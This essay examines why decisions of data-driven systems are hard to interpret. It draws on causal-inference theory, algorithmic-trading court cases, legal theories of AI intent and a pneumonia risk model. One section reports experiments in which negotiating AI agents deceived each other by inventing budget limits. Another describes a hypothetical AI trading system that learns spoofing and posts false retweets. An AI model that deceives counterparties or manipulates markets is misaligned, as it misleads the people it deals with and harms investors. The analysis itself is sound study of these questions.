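# Causes, goals and intentions in complex data-driven systems, and why their decisions become hard to interpret

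## The argument and the ideas it depends on

A data-driven system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, unlike a conventional program, whose rules a person wrote. Banks use data-driven systems to score borrowers, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and sellers use them to set prices. Chatbots are also data-driven systems. When one of these systems produces a decision that matters to somebody, people ask what caused it, what it was for, and what anyone intended by it, as they would about a human decision. Writers in law, philosophy and computer science have argued that these questions become harder to answer, and perhaps unanswerable, as the systems infer more from correlations and grow more complex.

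In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) invent the case of Lucie, who applies online for a mortgage and is refused within minutes because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. (A neural network is a web of simple arithmetic units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones.) The bank hides nothing from her. Its staff show her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections. They describe how training led it to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. They let her watch her 100,000 or so input numbers pass through the layers until 550 comes out. Yet neither Lucie nor the bank can tell whether her score was due to her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French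 film she follows on Twitter.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Inference moves from relations that people state to correlations that a computer fits.
2. The fitted function grows too large for anyone to survey.
3. People can therefore no longer read causes, goals or intentions off the system.
4. Explaining a decision and judging it both require causes, goals and intentions.
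5. The decisions of such systems therefore become hard to explain, to contest, or to blame anyone for.

Different writers put the weight in different places. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, stresses size: many models work on correlations among so many variables that human-scale reasoning cannot interpret them. He adds that design and use involve so many hands that accountable parties become difficult to pinpoint. A survey of the field, *Intelligent Computing* (2022), traces poor interpretability to correlation itself and recommends causal inference as the cure. The legal version comes from Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, who separates "weak" black boxes, where probing can still rank what mattered to the output, from "strong" ones, where it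 cannot. (A black box is a system whose route from input to output people cannot follow.)

Whether size or correlation makes a system's decisions hard to interpret affects how to fix the problem. A small correlational model is enough if the problem is size, but if the problem is correlation, such a model only makes the correlation easier to see and leaves the causes as obscure as before.

### Prediction without explanation: a short history

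People have fitted functions to data since at least the early nineteenth century, when Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet used linear regression (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020, *Interpretable Machine Learning*). A linear regression predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others, and anyone can read the weights. Statisticians traditionally kept their models simple from the start, while machine-learning researchers let the complexity vary and kept whichever version predicted best on data held back from the fitting.

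The statistician Leo Breiman argued from this difference in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which describes two cultures. The first, which by his estimate included 98% of statisticians, assumes a form for the process that generated the data, estimates its parameters, and draws conclusions about nature. The second treats the process as unknown and judges a function only by how well it predicts. Breiman sided with the second. He wrote that conclusions from an assumed model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He also reported that a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an error of 3.4% on a letter-recognition task, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, and advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards.

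Some of Breiman's own examples show that a readable model can leave unsettled which variables are important. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear equation, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. The three he prints as an illustration have almost no variables in common, so each implies that different variables are important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film whose witnesses tell incompatible stories. Even equations that fit on a single line can therefore lack identifiability, the property that the evidence a method allows fits only one explanation.

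He also describes a study of delays in Colorado's criminal courts. He showed the assembled judges a decision tree, the kind of model he graded A+ for interpretability. One of its branches separated off District N, where cases took longer. On his way out, he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N "were dragging their feet". The judge had inferred a cause, and something close to a motive, from a correlation between district and delay. The tree's complexity did not cause his mistake.

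Anderson (2008), then the editor of *Wired*, went much further than Breiman. In *The End of Theory*, he wrote that "correlation supersedes causation" and argued that with enough data science could do without models or mechanisms. He also dismissed motives, asking, "Who knows why people do what they do?" Three days later CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay a new low point for the magazine. Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, saw the same practice as a threat. She wrote that data mining and profiling relieve people and organisations of the burden of interpreting events, and she set this "data behaviourism" against due process.

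These disputes are now in the past. In the 2010s a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, won a leading image-recognition contest, and Molnar and colleagues found that research on interpretability took off around 2015. The networks behind current language models are much larger than Lucie, with its 150,000 connections. They have billions of parameters, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and training tunes these automatically.

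### Causes in the world and causes inside the system

The question "what caused this?" can mean what produces the outcome in the world or what in the system produced its output, and people often confuse the two. Molnar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. Wet ground today helps predict tomorrow's weather because today's weather affects both. In a forecasting model, wet ground can be a real cause of the forecast, since changing that input changes the forecast, but wetting the actual ground does not make it rain.

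The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The table follows his 2018 paper, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

| Level | Example | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does a symptom indicate about a disease? | Records of what occurs together |
| Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | An experiment, or records plus assumptions about causes |
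| Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | A model of the mechanism, applied to the case at hand |

Seeing concerns P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where someone observes x. Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone intervenes from outside to set the variable to x, "overriding its natural causes", as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) puts it. Imagining concerns the probability that y would have happened under x, given that something else actually happened under x′.

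A correlation and an intervention can point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one week in five is a holiday week, and that a shop charges a high price in 80% of holiday weeks and 10% of ordinary ones. At the high price it sells out in 90% of holiday weeks and 30% of ordinary weeks. At the low price the figures are 100% and 50%. The shop's records will show that it sold out in 70% of its high-price weeks and only 53% of its low-price weeks, so a high price is a good sign of a sell-out. But if the owner fixed the high price all year, the shop would sell out in 42% of weeks, against 60% at the low price. With z for the kind of week, the two calculations are:

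P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Only the last factor differs. Holidays are overrepresented among the high-price weeks in the records because holidays prompted the high price, and the intervention removes that link. The second formula is correct only if nothing besides the kind of week affects both price and sales. Pearl points out that in a case like this, no amount of data can confirm or refute that assumption.

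A correlational model predicts from what tends to occur together without representing what causes what, so it is a poor guide to action however many parameters it has. This argument does not extend to every data-driven system. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary pattern learning at the level of seeing, but it places bandits, learners that choose among actions and observe the payoffs, at the level of doing. For example, a pricing program that varies its own prices and records the sales is running experiments. Language models are harder to place because the text they train on contains people's reports of experiments and explanations of causes. Experiments are needed to determine whether a predictor can also acquire a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work.

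Causes inside the system are much easier to find. Pearl observes that doctors cannot rerun a trial on the same patients to see how they would have done without the drug. Anyone with access to a program can rerun it on the same case with one input changed. Lucie's bank could raise the income figure in her file, leave the other numbers alone, and run the network again. This is a counterfactual test, and if the network always gives the same output for the same input, the answer is exact for her case. The bank in Cappelen and Dever's story never tries it. Lucie asks about three items in her file, and the staff offer her the whole calculation, which is useless to her.

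A hundred thousand inputs can be combined in far more ways than anyone could test, and some feature attribution methods instead divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Molnar and colleagues warn that changing one of several correlated inputs can also create cases unlike any in the training data, where the model's behaviour may be misleading. The test also shows only what affects the score, not whether a higher income would make Lucie more likely to repay.

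### Finding a goal without following the mechanism

Goals are visible only at some levels of description. Marr (1982) illustrated this in *Vision* with the example of bird flight, which we cannot explain by studying only feathers, since we need aerodynamics to make sense of them. He held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

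The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers how the device computes. The register represents prices in ordinary digits and adds them from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The implementational level covers what physically carries out the procedure, which may be transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr considered the levels only loosely coupled, and compared them to descriptions of a bottle of gas, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure without writing an equation for each particle.

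If Marr was right, people can still state the goal of a function that is too large to examine in full. Small neural networks provide some evidence for this. Researchers had found networks that performed modular addition (clock arithmetic) through seemingly different internal circuits, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identified one abstract solution behind them all. But the researchers already knew which problem the networks were solving. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks do not clearly separate algorithm from implementation, so an explanation may have to span levels that Marr treated separately.

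In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three stances for predicting what a chess computer will do. The physical stance uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, for example to predict that it will not respond because it is unplugged. The design stance uses the program and assumes that each part works as designed. The intentional stance treats the machine as having beliefs and desires, and predicts the most rational move for a player who wants checkmate. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance. He wrote that the intentional stance "works when no other sort of prediction of their behavior is manageable".

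This counts directly against the third line of the argument. Those machines ran programs that people had written, so their opacity did not come from fitted correlations, and their complexity was the reason for ascribing goals to them. Yet the method assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. Everyone knows what a chess program is for, and Dennett's predictions hold only to the extent that the machine pursues that goal well. When a system's goal is itself in doubt, an observer must infer it from behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour, so the Rashomon effect applies to goals as well as to models.

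### Whose goals, whose intentions

"The goal of the system" may refer to its designers' purpose, the purpose of the organisation that deployed it, or something that the trained system itself steers towards. In Lucie's case, the designers trained the network to match the scores of past human assessors. Matching those scores is its objective, the quantity that training makes a system increase or reduce. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the bank presumably cares about, whether she will repay. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the medical example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. A system may also acquire a learned goal, an outcome it actually steers towards, that matches neither the objective nor anyone's purpose.

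An intention is narrower than a goal. It is an outcome that someone chooses an action to bring about, as distinct from a side effect. The intentions of designers and deployers are not stored in a network's weights, so the network's size does not hide them. Investigators can look for them in correspondence, contracts and design documents, as they always have, and now also in the choice of objective and training data. They may find that no single person intended or even foresaw the outcome. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that this is the main difficulty for liability. Harm reaches people through particular applications, along a causal path that includes many human actions, and talk of "autonomous" and "unexplainable" technology draws attention away from those actions.

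Whether a system can have intentions of its own remains in dispute. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the positions in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Some philosophers deny that language models have communicative intentions, because the models lack motivations and take no part in joint activity, while one recent paper argues that they do have such intentions in a weak sense. Freire, Nahon and colleagues find no strong evidence of real intentionality and note that adopting Dennett's stance assumes nothing about what a system really is. They prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives stay grounded in human design and use. The term fits a system with an unplanned learned goal less well than one that does what its designers specified.

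### What "interpreting a decision" can mean

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if its workings can be explained to a person in terms that the person understands. People use the word "interpretability" to ask for at least four things, each with its own requirements.

Predicting a system's decision requires the least understanding of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing whether people can do this by giving them an explanation and an input and asking what the model will output. A person might succeed by using correlations in past outputs, or by knowing only the system's goal, as Dennett's chess player does.

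Explaining a decision requires identifying a cause inside the system. The corresponding test is to ask people what would have to change to produce a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanation, which gives the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan application, from global explanation, which describes the patterns in a model's behaviour. Lucie wants a local explanation.

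To justify a decision, someone has to say what it was for and show that it served that purpose. The justification therefore depends on the deployer's goal and on how well the system's objective fits that goal. It depends on causes in the world only sometimes. A lender forecasting repayment can rely on a stable correlation, though there may be other objections to using it. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment causes, because treating is an intervention.

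Assigning blame has the most requirements. Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. Pearl places this question at the top level of his hierarchy because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had not acted. Many kinds of blame also require that somebody had an intention, though others require only carelessness.

The fourth line of the argument is therefore too sweeping, because none of these tasks needs the full set in every case. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some decisions need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Their examples include postal-code sorting and ad servers. They think explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters, such as a kind of unfairness nobody thought to test for.

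### Four questions for any case

Since the steps of the argument can fail separately, a verdict on "complex systems" in general is worth little. Four questions bring the argument down to a particular decision:

1. What was obscured? The answer should say whether it was a cause in the world, a cause inside the system, a goal or an intention, and in the last two cases whose.
2. Was complexity the reason? One check is to ask whether a small, readable model fitted to the same data would have hidden the same thing. Secrecy is another candidate. Chesterman, in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, separates proprietary opacity, which a court order can lift, from complex opacity, which experts can work through, and from natural opacity, which may call for new forms of explanation or for keeping machines out of some decisions.
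3. What did people recover, and how? A rerun with one input changed, a search through company documents and an examination of a network's internal parts yield different kinds of evidence, and each may leave more than one explanation standing.
4. What follows for judging the output? A cause that nobody can find may be fatal to a claim for damages and make no difference to whether a forecast deserves trust.

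## Trading programs and the search for human intent

Traders used computer programs long before those programs learned from data. Programmers wrote the rules by hand, and the programs followed them faster than any person could watch. When a program's trades looked suspicious, judges asked what the people who had commissioned or written it intended or knew. This works when somebody chose the rules, but Bathaee argues that it fails when the program learns them through training.

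### A decoy in the copper market

In 2011 the trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs to trade commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a good at a set price on a later date. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a judgment of the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, describes one round of his copper trading. Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale at 32755 in the exchange's units, slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand appeared to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32755. The software then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 while offering 184 for sale at 32770 and then 32765. Once it had bought its five contracts, it cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks the software repeated the process tens of thousands of times and earned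 Coscia $1.4 million.

Congress had made this practice, called spoofing, a crime in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling orders alone was therefore not enough for a conviction. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. The judges replied that a legitimate trader places an order meaning to trade and cancels it if a certain condition arises later, whereas Coscia never meant to trade on his large orders.

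Only two of the six items of evidence that the Seventh Circuit listed against Coscia came from the testimony of the programmer, Jeremiah Park, though Bathaee writes that the conviction rested on it. Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy". He had written them to cancel the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when another trader filled part of one, or when the small orders had gone through. The other four items are statistics. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was at most 2.6. On a second exchange, he made 96% of all cancellations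 in one type of oil future. The judges held that no single item necessarily proved spoofing but that together they were enough, and they upheld his three-year prison sentence.

An investigator could compile the same four statistics about a learned program without reading its code. They would show that the large orders worked as decoys, but not that anyone wanted decoys. In Coscia's case, Park's account of the instructions he received linked the decoys to Coscia's intent.

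Park could recite the cancellation rules in court, so complexity was not an obstacle in this case. But intent was often hard to prove even with hand-written programs. Bathaee reports that most early lawsuits over high-frequency trading failed, some because the plaintiffs could not allege intent clearly enough to get past the first stage. One court held that a private claim of manipulation requires a "conscious object" of influencing futures prices, and that knowing one's trades might affect those prices is not enough.

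### Ten bitcoins for one ether

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) depended on what a programmer knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, the trader whose standing offers to buy and sell keep a market active. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to make the matching changes to the program, so it lost access to those prices.

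B2C2, another market-maker, used software that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, had anticipated that there might one day be too few orders to work from, so he gave the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. On 19 April Quoine's platform automatically closed the positions of two customers who had been trading with borrowed ether, and bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from Boonen's fallback. In 13 trades the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

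Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which can undo a contract when one side was mistaken and the other knew it. But no person had taken part in making these contracts. According to Asia Law Network, the judges therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted, when that person had to have it, and what kind of knowledge was necessary. They chose Boonen's knowledge, because his software could do only what he had programmed it to do. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and whether he had acted to exploit that. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, they considered his knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was made, while the trial court had considered only the time of programming. A programmer who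 learns before a contract is made that people are accepting a fallback price by mistake therefore cannot rely on not having known this when he wrote the software.

Boonen had chosen the price to keep his software running, and the judges found that he did not know of any mistake. They also held that the customers had been wrong only about how the platform worked, which the doctrine does not cover. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Nobody had predicted how the several hand-written programs would interact, but the judges could still ask Boonen why he had chosen the number 10.

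The Singapore Court of Appeal tied this reasoning to deterministic programs, meaning programs that always produce the same output from the same input. It added that such a program does just what it was programmed to do and cannot develop responses of its own. But a trained neural network like the one that scored Lucie can be deterministic even though nobody chose what its outputs would be. The court's method works only if someone chose the rule, which determinism does not guarantee. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose mental state counts when a non-deterministic system makes the contract.

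### A program told only to make a profit

Bathaee imagines a designer who builds a trading system from deep neural networks and gives it the goal of maximising profit. The system receives share prices, news feeds and access to a Twitter account. Within months it is consistently profitable. It places many orders and quickly withdraws some, and it often retweets news articles before and after it trades. The designer cannot tell what the retweets contribute or why the system withdraws particular orders. Then the price crashes within seconds for a share that the system often trades, and the system makes money. Investors sue, alleging that the system manipulated the market with phantom orders and retweeted false statements.

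Bathaee sorts the legal tests of intent into three kinds and argues that a black box can defeat all of them:

- **Effect intent** means that someone intended the unlawful result, which here is a distorted price. The designer intended only to make a profit. No instruction in the code tells the system to spoof, so no programmer can testify as Park did. The network may simply have fitted a pattern in which prices rose after traders placed and withdrew orders. Failing to prohibit this was probably negligent, but fraud requires more than negligence.
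- **Basis intent** concerns the reasons for an action or opinion. Suppose a bank uses a learned model to value houses and gives the valuations to investors in mortgages. An investor suspects that the model ignored floor area. The bank can reply that the model received the floor area, and perhaps that the number of bathrooms mattered more to it. The investor cannot show that the model gave floor area too little weight.
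- **Gatekeeping intent** determines whether a claim can go ahead at all. In the United States, someone who challenges a neutral law because it affects racial groups unequally must show discriminatory intent. A judge who follows a sentencing program trained on biased past sentences has no such intent, so the challenge may fail before any expert examines the program. Rejected borrowers can face a similar obstacle.

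Bathaee divides tests of causation into two kinds. Conduct-regulating tests, such as proximate cause, limit liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. He argues that if a system's creator cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either. Conduct-nexus tests require a connection between the unlawful conduct and the harm. For example, if a fund's AI bought shares in a company that had lied about its research, the fund must show that it relied on the lie, but the AI may have given the research figures no weight.

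How badly these tests fail depends on whether the black box is strong or weak. The investors cannot learn what was decisive by probing a strong one. Probing a weak one gives a loose ranking of its inputs, which might show them what kind of tweet influenced the trading system, but not its strategy. An input that ranks low overall may still be decisive in a particular case. Bathaee acknowledges that both types are idealisations.

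Bathaee's argument about reliance is weaker than his argument about effect intent. Reliance depends on a cause inside the system, which a counterfactual test can often find. He notes that an expert could change the inputs to a saved copy of the fund's AI and observe how its decisions change. If the fund kept no copy, the problem is its records rather than the AI itself. The test would also fail on a strong black box, but it is hard to see how any program that people can rerun could be one, since reruns show at least whether changing a particular input changes a particular decision.

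Effect intent fails for a different reason. The designer wanted a profit when he built the system and never thought of manipulating the market, and a complete explanation of the network would not change that. But it could reveal the strategy that the system learned. If the designer then discovered that his system was spoofing and kept running it, he would be doing so knowingly.

Investigators may also be able to test why the system learned to place and withdraw orders by retraining it in a simulated market where withdrawn orders do not affect prices. If it no longer learned to do this, the result would suggest that training had favoured the practice because it moved prices. This would be evidence of a learned goal, but the designer would still lack the intent that spoofing requires.

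Bathaee rejects minimum standards of transparency because they might prohibit the most capable systems. He also rejects a general rule of strict liability, which means liability without fault, because people cannot take precautions against harms that they cannot predict. He proposes a sliding scale instead:

| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation apply. | Relying on a system that one does not understand is evidence about one's own intent and about whether the harm was foreseeable. |
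| **Less supervision** | The tests are relaxed, and creators and users are liable if they failed to take reasonable care. | Liability is broad, and creators and users bear the risks of the system's opacity. |

The trading system belongs in the bottom right corner, where the question is whether it was reasonable to let an opaque program trade and post messages unsupervised. When the law requires reasons for a decision, Bathaee would make the user of an autonomous black box prove that its decisions were justified.

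### Judging the people behind the program

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI systems lack human-like intentions, but argue that the law can manage without them. They compare an AI system to an agent acting on someone else's behalf, and hold that the people and companies who use it are responsible. They suggest that courts could presume that the system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where liability would require that a human defendant acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely, courts could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the system acted reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

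Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers people's states of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this requirement, fear of lawsuits would discourage people from saying things that are true and valuable. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI system has no freedom of speech to protect. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they would treat the chatbot like a defectively designed product and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in selecting training data, filtering outputs, testing the system and warning users.

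This argument is more convincing for compensation than for punishment. The people who design and use the system can lose their liberty, and Coscia went to prison only after a jury found that he had intended to cancel his orders. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money, so imprisoning a designer for unreasonable design would need a further argument.

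Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), claim that legal intent has never depended only on what is in someone's mind. In one of their examples, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking, but the court enforced it because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge and intentions to the corporation. Gervais and Nay therefore ask when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would consider how much initiative the system shows, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. People and companies, never the system itself, would bear the resulting responsibility.

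Their examples combine two practices, inferring an intention and imputing one. The jurors in Coscia's case inferred his intention from evidence, and they could have been wrong about it. When a court imputes an employee's intention to a corporation, it applies a rule and doesn't discover anything about a corporate mind. In Bathaee's example of a trading system, it would be a mistake to infer that the designer intended to manipulate the market. A court could only impute that intention to him, and it would need a justification other than evidence of what he intended.

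### Two experiments on AI agents

Gervais and Nay report two experiments on whether AI agents show the kinds of behaviour from which courts infer intent. In the first, an agent had to build a web server that checks its users' identities. In each of fifty trials, the environment interfered with missing software components, file permission errors, network port conflicts, and settings that became corrupted mid-task. The order and severity of these problems varied at random. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched goals. It hardly ever just repeated a failed command, and instead tried other methods, such as another programming language.

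The model completed the task most often when all four problems were present. Gervais and Nay suggest that the combination forced the model to abandon its original approach instead of patching it. They do not report the completion rates or name the model, and they divided only fifty trials among several levels of severity, so each level had few trials.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in each of a hundred sessions. One had instructions to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and obtain the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a contract template or suggested tactics. They reached an agreement every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and included terms that were not in their instructions. They also misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits.

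The first experiment provides little evidence about whether the system had intentions of its own, because the experimenters supplied the goal and the agent kept to it. A hand-written program with enough fallback methods might do the same, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. The second experiment is more informative because nobody told the agents to deceive. Whether such deception is unlawful depends on the setting. Defendants in a later spoofing case compared spoofing to misrepresenting one's negotiating position, which they said was not fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that the court upheld all their convictions.

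Gervais and Nay tested only some aspects of behaviour, in controlled environments, and acknowledge that their results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human direction. They present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI agent was the first to assess how purposeful AI agents are.

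The experiments are more useful as evidence about people. A company that has read about agents inventing budget limits cannot easily claim it had no reason to expect the same from its own negotiating agent. Gervais and Nay make the same point about recklessness, which requires a person to be aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk and disregard it.

### From intention to foreseeability

These replies focus on who should have expected the harm rather than who intended it. Bathaee had argued that foreseeability tests also fail for learned systems. Whether he is right depends on how specifically the harm is described. Nobody could have predicted that his trading system would retweet a particular false story before a particular trade. It is much easier to predict that a profit-maximising system able to withdraw orders and post messages might manipulate prices, and Bathaee predicted this in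 2018. But if the harm is described only as something an opaque system might do, nearly every harm is foreseeable, and the test becomes close to strict liability. Bathaee moves in this direction when he writes that for unsupervised black boxes the question is "one of conceivability, not foreseeability".

The replies therefore shift the problem to a question that evidence can help answer. Tests and past incidents can show what a type of system tends to do, but no investigation can find an intention that the designer never had. Courts have begun to use this approach. Gervais and Nay describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. The court let claims proceed without having to decide whether the chatbot intended anything, because the company knew or should have known that users could become emotionally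 dependent.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm through actions that nobody can trace directly to a human intention. Gervais and Nay give the example of a trading system that develops a manipulative strategy that no programmer, deployer or user intended. They would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy it, and would treat a deliberate failure to test it as possible evidence that the deployer knew of the risk. They also suggest that legislatures could make it an offence to create certain unjustifiable risks, even if no harm results. Still, they consider criminal law the least suitable area of law for dealing with harm from AI.

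Part of the gap remains even with these changes. Suppose a company tests its trading system thoroughly, limits what it can do and monitors it closely, but the system finds a way to manipulate the market that nobody could reasonably have expected. The company has been neither reckless nor negligent, so investors who lost money can recover it only if the law imposes strict liability or somebody has insured against the loss. Bathaee accepts strict liability for autonomous systems in especially dangerous uses, including highly interconnected markets.

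It may also be hard to find anyone to hold responsible. Gervais and Nay note that in several American states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities can locate, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that role. She argues that this is a problem of enforcement, and that making AI agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it.

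## Two hospital risk models: a hidden cause and a substituted goal

Bathaee's trading system is hypothetical and opaque in several ways, so it cannot show whether complexity alone hides causes and goals. Two hospital examples test this better because researchers could examine the data and the objectives. In the first, models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. In the second, a score ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, although hospitals used it to find people who needed help.

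### Asthma as a sign of safety

In the 1990s a research project in Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting whether a patient would die. It used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of these patients had died. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

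The models differed greatly in size but had similar accuracy. One used nine findings and ten parameters, few enough for a paper form, while a neural network had about 600 weights. The researchers had each model select the patients it rated most likely to survive, in groups ranging from 10% to 60% of the total, and counted how many died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point. When the models selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group died.

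One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that rates patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen is above a certain level. On one of the project's data sets, this method also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The pattern was real because doctors thought these patients were in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides (Caruana, 2017), adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

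A logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings, learned the same pattern, and the researchers assumed that the neural networks had too. They could correct the regression by changing one weight. They also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, but could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. They therefore decided not to use the networks on patients, even though the networks were the most accurate models.

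### A correct prediction and a fatal decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of pneumonia patients with asthma die, compared with 5% of those without asthma. Suppose also that all the patients with asthma receive intensive care, and that 10% of them would die without it. A model that gives patients with asthma a 2% risk matches the records exactly, and it will stay accurate for new patients as long as doctors treat them the same way. But if a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 3%, 100 of every 1,000 patients with asthma will die instead of 20.

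The model predicts one quantity and the decision depends on another:

P(death | asthma) = 0.02

P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) = 0.10

Splitting the first quantity by treatment, t, shows why the second is missing from the records:

P(death | asthma) = Σ_t P(death | asthma, t) · P(t | asthma)

Since every patient with asthma received intensive care, the probability of going without it is zero, and the death rate without it drops out of the sum. More records from the same hospitals would not help estimate that rate. Even if doctors had withheld intensive care from a few of these patients, they would probably have chosen the mildest cases, whose death rate would be misleadingly low. This is confounding by treatment, in which the model attributes the effect of the care to the condition that prompted it.

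Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues listed the same assumption as a limitation, since their data came only from inpatients. The assumption fails for asthma. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have supplied the missing death rates, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would have died at home who would have survived in hospital.

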